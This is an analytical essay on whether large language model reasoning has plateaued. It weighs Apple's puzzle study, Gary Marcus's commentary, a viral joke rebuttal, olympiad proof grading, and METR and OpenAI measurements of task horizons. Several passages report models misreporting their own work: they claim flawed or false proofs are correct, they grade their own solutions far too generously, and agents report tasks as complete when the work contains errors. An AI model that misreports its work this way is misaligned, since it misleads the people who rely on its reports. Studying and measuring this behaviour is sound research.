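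Even if models depend on familiar problems, progress can continue because developers can keep training them on new kinds of problems. How much progress this allows depends on how many examples each new kind of task requires and whether anyone can produce them. In the letter experiments, a tiny share of new data was enough for models to handle new combinations of operations. It helped much less with unfamiliar strings, unless the new examples closely resembled the test.

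## How the papers were turned into evidence of a plateau

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well to problems like those in their training data and badly to others. He took Apple's June 2025 puzzle study as confirmation, calling it "pretty devastating" to large language models in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*. By August, writers were citing the same puzzles as evidence about the future of the whole field.

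The four claims from the beginning help trace that change: (a) a model failed a task, (b) it failed because it cannot reason, (c) the training method has a limit, and (d) progress has stopped or will soon stop.

### Marcus's case

Marcus had other evidence besides Apple's puzzles. In 1998 he showed that multilayer perceptrons, simple predecessors of today's networks, failed on easy arithmetic and sentence-prediction problems outside their training data. A year later he published an experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. This failure to extrapolate was a central motivation for his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

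Marcus deserves some credit for identifying this weakness decades before it turned up again, but his prediction is loose because it doesn't specify how far a problem must be from the training data before a model fails. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he accepts that networks now cope with unfamiliar problems somewhat better than they did in 1998, so the remaining weakness is compatible with steady progress.

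Marcus also draws on Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who had reported similar failures in o1 before Apple's study. In an earlier essay, *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus used that work as an example of accuracy falling as problems get bigger. These results don't depend on Apple's puzzles or scoring, so they can't be explained by flaws such as a boat too small for six pairs to cross. But they don't settle the cause, because small errors that add up over a longer solution would produce the same pattern.

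Other papers by Kambhampati show that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does, and that reasoning that looks correct can still end in a wrong answer. His verdict was milder than Marcus's, whom he told that the models' failure to learn any single algorithm reliably was "not a complete deal killer" for using them.

Marcus's practical argument is about reliability. A user who had tried Claude only on Tower of Hanoi with four disks could easily have concluded that it had learned the method, but it failed with eight. The argument holds whatever caused the failure, because a company that wants to give a model long tasks needs to know where it stops being dependable, and can't learn this from good scores on short tasks or from the model's correct explanation of the method.

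The essay also prints a private message from Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the Apple study with Parshin Shojaee. Mirzadeh denied arguing that models lack intelligence merely because they have limits. He noted that models did no better when given the algorithm, and wrote that, judging by their thoughts, "their process is not logical and intelligent". This states claim (b) without hedging. It is a broad conclusion to draw from the traces, since the researchers had analysed those of only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

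### Which claim Marcus made

Despite his title, Marcus did not claim that progress in AI had ended. He expected language models to remain useful for at least the next decade, particularly for coding, brainstorming and writing. He wrote that neither neural networks nor deep learning was dead, and that other kinds of deep learning might eventually thrive, especially those that "play nicer with symbols". He did make a version of claim (c), that language models are not a direct route to the kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could transform society for the good.

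The same essay contains most of an argument for (d). In November 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that developers might find new scaling laws for the computation a model uses while it answers. Marcus read this as a concession that larger pretraining runs were no longer enough. He called Apple's study "bad news" for anyone who hoped reasoning models would take over as the source of improvement. If pretraining has stopped producing gains and reasoning doesn't work either, language models have no obvious way left to improve.

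Apple's study doesn't support the second half of that argument, since the reasoning models reached larger puzzles than the standard ones before they failed.

### His answers to the critics

Marcus's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* answered the objections a few days later, some of them well. He conceded that the researchers should have dealt with solutions too long for the models to print, but noted that eight disks take only 255 moves, well within the limit. To people who dismissed the paper as the work of an intern, he replied that Shojaee was also a promising doctoral student, that she had shared lead authorship with Mirzadeh, and that what mattered was the quality of the work.

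Marcus's answer about larger models is less convincing. He granted that they might do better, and mentioned a report that OpenAI's o3-pro could solve at least one of the puzzles some of the time, but he objected that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which task. That is a fair point about reliability, but it doesn't support his conclusion that the paper is a clear sign that "scaling is not the answer". Apple's researchers didn't set out to measure how accuracy changes with model size. Marcus also found it ominous that models could manage six disks and then collapse by eight. A steep drop between the two is less mysterious than it sounds, because the eight-disk solution is about four times as long.

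When critics pointed out that models can solve the puzzles by writing code, Marcus called this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", the approach he favours, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs. By that standard, giving a language model a code interpreter is already a step towards what he recommends. He thinks the combination isn't yet reliable or general enough, but this part of his case still counts against (d) because it describes a way for AI to keep improving.

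He also defended Apple's decision to leave tools out, using the same comparison to a maths exam as the revised paper.

Critics were pointing out that same week that the larger River Crossing puzzles are impossible to solve, a serious objection that Marcus didn't list or discuss. When he granted that at least one of Apple's four puzzles wasn't perfect, he named Tower of Hanoi.

He argued that the four puzzles still count for a lot because dozens of other papers point the same way. One was a Salesforce study in which models scored only 35% on tasks that took several turns of conversation. In his follow-up essay, he added LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems designed to resist contamination, where models scored zero on the hard problems. This agreement makes it less likely that Apple's results come from a quirk of its puzzles. But all these scores come from the models of one period,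 so they can't settle (d).

### From "may" to "just proved"

In their paper's conclusion, Apple's researchers wrote only that current approaches "may be encountering" fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning. VentureBeat quoted a much stronger version from an X post by Ruben Hassid, whose company makes a tool that writes LinkedIn posts. Hassid wrote that Apple had "just proved" that models like Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini "don't actually reason at all" and only memorise patterns. He replaced "may" with "proved" and treated a failure above a certain puzzle size as a complete inability to reason, even though the models solved many of the puzzles.

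In its own summary, by contrast, VentureBeat said Apple's researchers believed that the design and performance of reasoning models is "not a viable path" to AGI. That is claim (c), which is closer to what Marcus wrote than to the paper's conclusion about generalizable reasoning.

By Marcus's count, more than 150,000 people read his essay, a record for his newsletter. The Guardian published an adaptation, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, in which he called the force of Apple's paper undeniable but admitted that it left a loose end. The headline blurs the difference between small and large versions of Tower of Hanoi. In the original essay, Marcus wrote that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn to solve the puzzle, but also that many adults go wrong with eight disks. The models could solve the small versions that a child might learn on but failed at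 the sizes that defeat many adults.

The Guardian piece also describes the systems that collapsed as "ChatGPT, Claude and Deepseek". The OpenAI model in Apple's puzzle tests was o3-mini, a small model and one of several behind ChatGPT. Readers can't tell the date of the result from the product name, because ChatGPT keeps its name when OpenAI replaces the model. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (Dubach, 2025), a blog post last updated in February 2026, has a similar problem. It lists "all models collapse at high complexity" among its key takeaways. That was a reasonable summary of Apple's experiment in June 2025, but someone reading it in 2026 could easily take "all models" to include ones that Apple never tested.

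The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, reposted Marcus's essay on its blog. In the comments, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the eight-disk puzzle, and another that an unnamed model had solved nine disks, though only at off-peak times. These two anecdotes don't overturn Apple's measurements, which came from repeated runs of other models, but they show that general claims about language models and Tower of Hanoi were open to challenge within weeks.

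Some of the trade press was more careful. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* said that reasoning models can reason "up to a point". It also quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who wrote that people were vastly overstating the conclusions. According to VentureBeat, Mollick called the idea that language models were "hitting a wall" premature. He compared it with earlier warnings of "model collapse", the prediction that models would deteriorate as they trained on text written by other models.

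Mollick's reply shows that some people were already reading claim (d) into a paper that doesn't make it. The Decoder reported that sceptics saw Apple's paper and similar studies as confirmation that these systems can't really reason, and worried that this could limit the progress of advanced AI. It is reasonable to ask whether it could, but concluding that it will skips over (c), since a weakness in one year's models limits progress only if the next year's models must share it.

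### The joke reply

Meanwhile, a reply to Apple's paper went through much the same process in the opposite direction. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI governance at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, had Claude Opus write a response titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* and posted it with the model as lead author, under the name "C. Opus". The reply made a sound point about the impossible River Crossing puzzles and a faulty one about the output limit, and it reported a small test in which models solved Tower of Hanoi by writing a program.

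On 13 June, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called the reply to Apple's study a "detailed rebuttal". A blog post from the same day, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Research* (2025), suggested that "C. Opus" might be Anthropic's model but still treated the reply as serious research.

9to5Mac changed a quotation in Opus and Lawsen's reply. They had quoted a model that broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long", which 9to5Mac rendered as "to save tokens". The original wording could mean that the model found the list tedious or thought nobody would read it. The new wording suggests that the model knew about its output limit, which is what Opus and Lawsen were trying to show.

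A second quotation seems to have come about in a similar way. 9to5Mac summed up Lawsen's conclusion in its own words, writing that without artificial limits on output, the models seem "perfectly capable of reasoning about high-complexity tasks", and then added, "At least in terms of algorithm generation." Fudzilla, a technology news site, printed the first sentence as Lawsen's own and left out the qualification. It also dismissed Apple's work as "theatre" rather than science.

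VentureBeat wrote that it was not prepared to say Apple's researchers were wrong. Later in the same article, it reported that asking the models for a program had "eliminated the collapse entirely", and that this suggested they hadn't failed to reason. The test covered one of the four puzzles, and the reply described its experiments as preliminary.

Two publications wrongly attributed the reply to Anthropic. AI Central's *The Anthropic Rebuttal* credited it to "the makers of Claude" and said it would be even more impressive if Claude had written it. Claude had in fact written most of it. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* began by saying that Apple's debunking of AI "has been debunked". A note later corrected the attribution. The article also misstated the reply's best point, saying the impossible puzzle had six people instead of six pairs.

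These articles overstated the reply's evidence as much as others had overstated Apple's. They presented a handful of programs for one puzzle as proof that models reason, after others had presented Apple's results on four puzzles as proof that they don't. Rohan Paul helped spread both stories. VentureBeat quoted his widely shared thread, which summed up the reply as "Token limits, not logic, froze the models". In his follow-up essay, Marcus recommended another of Paul's threads, about the programming benchmark that Marcus saw as support for Apple.

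Lawsen then explained that he had meant the paper as a joke. The Decoder quotes him on its sudden popularity: "honestly? It was kind of scary." Kellogg reproduces a longer passage in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, where Lawsen says he intended the satire to be obvious. A researcher in the field then told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about this quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," he writes. Readers could not easily tell his parody from the papers it resembled, and several outlets had reported it without checking its arithmetic.

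Defenders of Apple's paper could then quickly dismiss the reply as a joke. Marcus called it "an error-ridden joke" and "a put on". He was right about the errors, and he had already answered the argument about the output limit. But he didn't address the impossible puzzles in either of his two follow-up essays. Getting six pairs across a river in a three-seat boat is impossible no matter who pointed it out or why. When people attacked Shojaee for being an intern, Marcus himself had said they should judge the work, not its author.

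He also quoted the computational linguist Maria Sukhareva, who concluded that the "LLM-generated debunking is weak at best" and that Apple's paper still stood. Her view was more mixed than this suggests, since she calls River Crossing the paper's biggest weakness in her blog post defending it. In *Thinking about ‘the illusion of thinking’*, a 19 June article for RCR Wireless, Sukhareva (2025) set the joke aside, asked whether the reply refuted Apple's thesis, and answered "Not quite".

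On Bluesky, Kellogg called the reply a joke paper but noted that it had still found real problems with Apple's study, including a puzzle that was impossible to solve. RCR Wireless similarly wrote in its correction that the reply being a joke changed the story but not the arguments.

### Readers who expected less of the paper

Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, objected that the debate seemed to allow only real thinking or mere memorisation. According to The Decoder, he argued that people and models both work mostly in between. Someone catching a ball relies on learned shortcuts and doesn't solve equations of motion. A learner may begin by memorising examples, move on to rough strategies and end up with broader rules, so a model's use of learned patterns doesn't settle how widely those patterns apply. VentureBeat reports a similar view from Pierre-Carl Langlais, who trains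 language models at the French company Pleias and suggested that models may be learning partial heuristics.

If Chan is right, a failure on a long puzzle still counts, but (b) is no longer a yes-or-no question, because a model could have a method that works for 60 moves but not for 250. Chan thought the useful question was how well such strategies work on complex real-world tasks, and that performance on theoretical puzzles was a poor basis for judging that.

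Chan described the fall in thinking tokens on large puzzles as models recognising their limitations, and called it "evidence of good judgment". This went further than the evidence, since only some responses read that way and others end with a list of wrong moves.

The software developer Simon Willison was less interested in the argument. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a short post of 15 June about Marcus's essay of the same name, Willison (2025) wrote that Apple's paper had received far more attention than it warranted. He thought its title had appealed to people who already believed that language models were overhyped junk. The paper looked to him like a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose weaknesses in language models, which amounts to little more than claim (a). He admitted that he had only skimmed it, so his post is a better guide to the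 paper's reception than to its quality.

Willison added that he cared whether language models were useful, not whether they would lead to AGI, and that reasoning models could already solve many problems that earlier models couldn't. Marcus replied that although the models had some use, he would still challenge claims that AGI was imminent. The two positions are compatible, because the models could be improving, as Willison said, and still fall well short of AGI.

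### The plateau essay of August

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, made a fuller case for a plateau in an August 2025 New Yorker essay titled *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* The essay appeared days after OpenAI released GPT-5, and its main evidence is the disappointment with that model, along with signs that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. Newport writes that developers had turned to refining models after pretraining, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. He cites Apple's puzzle study and the letter-puzzle study by Zhao and colleagues as reasons to doubt that such refinement would be enough.

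Marcus had combined most of the same points in June, but Newport goes further by moving from (c) to (d), though he poses (d) as a question. That step assumes that no other method will take over once pretraining slows down. The two papers serve as evidence for this assumption, but they are weak evidence. Apple's researchers didn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues trained their small models without any, so their results can't show that reinforcement learning has run out of gains.

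The reception of GPT-5 is at least evidence about change from one generation of models to the next, which (d) requires. But a model can improve on its predecessor and still disappoint people who had expected AGI, and expectations for GPT-5 were high. Two months before the release, Marcus was already writing of repeated failures to build something "worthy of the name GPT-5". Finding out whether progress had stopped required giving the old and new models the same tasks and comparing the results.

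## The olympiad proof study and the progress measured since

Students qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) through exams such as the AIME, which requires only numerical answers. The olympiad requires full proofs for six problems over two days. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on that March's olympiad within hours of the problems' release. All six averaged less than 5% of the marks.

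Three of the six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, later failed Apple's larger puzzles. The olympiad study's research group tested newer models on the 2026 olympiad, so its results can also help test claim (d), that progress has stopped or soon will.

### Proofs instead of answers

Problem 5 shows the difference between an answer and a proof. It asks for which positive whole numbers $k$ the expression

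$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^k$$

is a whole number for every positive whole number $n$. For $n=2$ it equals $(2+2^k)/3$, which is 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for the first four values of $k$. Anyone who tries a few cases will guess that the answer is the even numbers, and the guess is right. On the AIME, a correct guess would earn full marks. On the olympiad, a contestant also has to prove that every even $k$ works for every $n$.

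Each model made four attempts at each problem, for a total of 144 solutions. Four judges with experience at or near the level of a national olympiad team did the grading. Two of them independently marked each anonymised solution out of seven, with partial credit for real progress. Petrov and colleagues then asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade the same work, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. These are the average totals out of 42:

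| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | o3-mini as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14.1 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.4 | 19.0 | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 18.8 | 23.8 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 21.0 | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 17.1 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

None of the 144 solutions earned all seven marks. The main objections to Apple's study don't apply here, because every problem had a solution and the models didn't give up or reach their output limits. They consistently claimed to have solved the problems. Six problems are too few to rank the models reliably, but the lack of a single perfect solution is strong evidence that these models could not write proofs at this level.

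The judges recorded the first error in each solution, and the most common kind was faulty logic. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved a statement for a single index and then used it for all indices. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Models also tended to try the same wrong strategy in all four attempts, or to notice a pattern in small cases and assert that it always held. Their algebra and arithmetic were generally good, although DeepSeek-R1 made more mistakes in both.

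Petrov and colleagues trace some of these habits to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. On problem 5, QwQ derived that all even numbers satisfy the condition but then gave 2 as the answer, apparently to fit the format of a single boxed number. The researchers suggest that training methods such as GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, may not currently be enough for tasks that need rigorous logic. This is a cautious form of claim (c), that the training method has a limit.

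The explanation is plausible, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a proof when only the final answer is graded. But this is a limit of the reward, which developers can change if they find a reliable way to check proofs. The models of early 2025 couldn't check them reliably. o3-mini gave its own solutions about twenty times as many marks as the human judges did, so training a model on such grades would have rewarded it for presenting flawed proofs as correct.

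### The same test a year later

Scores rose within months. A later version of *Proof or Bluff?* covers eleven models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an updated DeepSeek-R1, and the best scored about 30%. Petrov and colleagues had also doubled the token limit for several models to 64,000, which may have raised their scores slightly. Nine of the 44 attempts at the geometry problem were now correct, but all nine used lengthy algebra rather than a geometric idea. The researchers still concluded that the models had severe limitations.

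Balunovic and colleagues found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the proofs of the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Experimental systems reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Epoch AI cautioned that those five were easy to medium by olympiad standards and needed no new capabilities, while the sixth was harder than anything an AI had solved at the olympiad before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI credited the systems with reliability because they had a single attempt and solved all three problems at a difficulty level where public models succeeded only some of the time.

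*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by the group behind MathArena, includes results from the USAMO of March 2026. The table also gives scores from BrokenArXiv, a test of whether models will claim to prove something false:

| Model | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
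| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 9.2% |

Even the lowest olympiad score in this table is higher than the best from 2025. The problems differed between the two years, so an easier exam could explain some of the rise, but hardly all of the rise from 5% to 95%. OpenAI documented GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after the competition, so in principle the model could have been trained on the solutions.

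The grading also changed in 2026, when a jury of three language models marked the proofs before people reviewed every solution. The jury's scores were almost the same as the final ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded leniently, giving Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1% compared with 47.0% after review, but this gap was far smaller than the twentyfold inflation of 2025. People who see a model's mark before giving their own may lean towards it, so the change could have raised scores a little.

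The official jury of the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, provided a check from outside the MathArena team. It agreed to grade the team's six submissions, knowing that they came from language models. The best one, from a DeepSeek model running inside a system built for writing proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

Models have improved less at recognising when they don't have a proof. BrokenArXiv tests this by taking a statement from the abstract of a recent paper, making it false (for instance by reversing an implication) and asking a model to prove it. A model passes if it points out the error or says that it can't provide a proof. Most models fail most of the time. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but claimed to prove the false statement in more than 60% of cases. The judges saw the same overconfidence in 2025, and only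 GPT-5.5 shows much less of it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* also reports that the best model's average score across all the platform's tests rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later. The 2025 figure is partly estimated, because the team does not run every model on every test and uses statistics to fill in the missing scores.

### Longer tasks

The research organisation METR has followed a different measure since early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

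$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta=1$, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main model in Apple's study, at about 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most estimates stayed within their earlier margins of error, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose to 60 minutes. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at no less than 16 hours, an increase of at least four doublings over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about thirteen months.

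METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The 16-hour estimate for Mythos therefore serves as a lower bound and can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down at the end. Growth had not stopped by then, though, because even half of 16 hours would be eight times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.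 This makes the early part of METR's trend look more impressive than it was. It can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was already past the range where difficulty barely rises.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn in the rest of the title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR estimated how long people would take on the longest tasks, so that part of the scale is less certain.

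Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that this did not surprise him. Such tasks lack the automatic checks that reinforcement learning relies on. These results are the best support so far for the kind of limit claim (c) describes, but researchers would need to repeat the tests with later models to show whether the limit persists.

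### Two more series

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. o1 scored about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index rose by about 12 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 and about 16 points a year after that, so there was no slowdown after GPT-5, although many people were disappointed with that model.

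It is harder to say whether progress has sped up. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, and the published report leaves out some of the key evidence. The blogger Zvi accepts the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate. Both an acceleration and an unchanged rate with one jump contradict a plateau.

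FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, shows the largest rise. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, as the technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answers in the original key could have lowered the 2025 score, but even if 42% of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong and the model had solved all of those problems, its true score would have been only 47%. OpenAI's access to some FrontierMath problems is a more serious reason for caution, since GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model.

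AI looks weaker on research mathematics when experts read whole proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a two-day meeting at Harvard where paid specialists graded AI solutions to research problems. Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. The specialists accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, and some solutions were borderline.

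Models can therefore produce claims faster than anyone can check them. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer has verified, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Most models readily claim to prove false statements, so the unverified manuscripts shouldn't count as evidence of progress until mathematicians have read them.

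### Research work inside AI companies

The strongest case against rapid progress comes from measurements of real work. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete tasks that its own researchers give them. In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted the first estimates, which covered January to July, as showing no growth. In November OpenAI published a longer series that used a revised method. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam now sees some growth, but far less than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

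Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate is 4 hours. Some of that gap exists because METR bases task length on the time a generally skilled programmer would need. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth as long. He estimates that the true gap is more than tenfold and widening.

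OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a different impression of the same work, because it reports success rates on longer tasks. These rose steeply between March and October. Fitting METR's curve to them gives a rough idea of how both accounts can be right. The calculation below uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
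| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a little slower than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The last row extends the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it was fitted to, so it is only a rough guide, and it is close to Naam's adjusted figure partly by luck. Still, the pattern makes sense, because agents now complete many long tasks they used to fail, but they fail short ones often enough that a researcher can't leave them unsupervised.

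The figures have other weaknesses. OpenAI was measuring its own products, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work they report as complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

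*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and without results from earlier models they don't show a trend. They do suggest that checkable engineering has improved faster than the judgement needed to turn it into good research.

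### Whether the puzzle scores predicted any of this

In the spring of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did badly on both Apple's puzzles and the olympiad proofs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, which are longer and more useful than an 11-move river crossing. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent writing software can run its code and correct its mistakes, which Apple's setup did not allow.

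The puzzles were also a poor guide to which models were better at mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing Tower of Hanoi with about eight or more disks, but Balunovic and colleagues ranked it among the three best models on the 2025 competitions, along with GPT-5 and Grok 4.

The puzzle scores were even worse as forecasts for later models. They gave no indication that models would write nearly perfect olympiad proofs within a year. The olympiad study didn't either, although it was a sounder test and directly measured the skill that improved.

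Later models have also improved at the kind of step-by-step work Apple tested. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher scores on puzzles and other serial tasks, even without a reasoning trace. The model's 50% time horizon without a trace is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

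The puzzles were more useful as a warning about reliability, which was Marcus's practical point. OpenAI's researchers have the same trouble with agents that finish a task but get part of it wrong. Accumulated slips can't fully explain the agents' failures, though. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but in the October figures it is closer to an eighth. Some short tasks must be much harder for agents than their length suggests, just as the river-crossing puzzle was harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro with five pairs than with a hundred.
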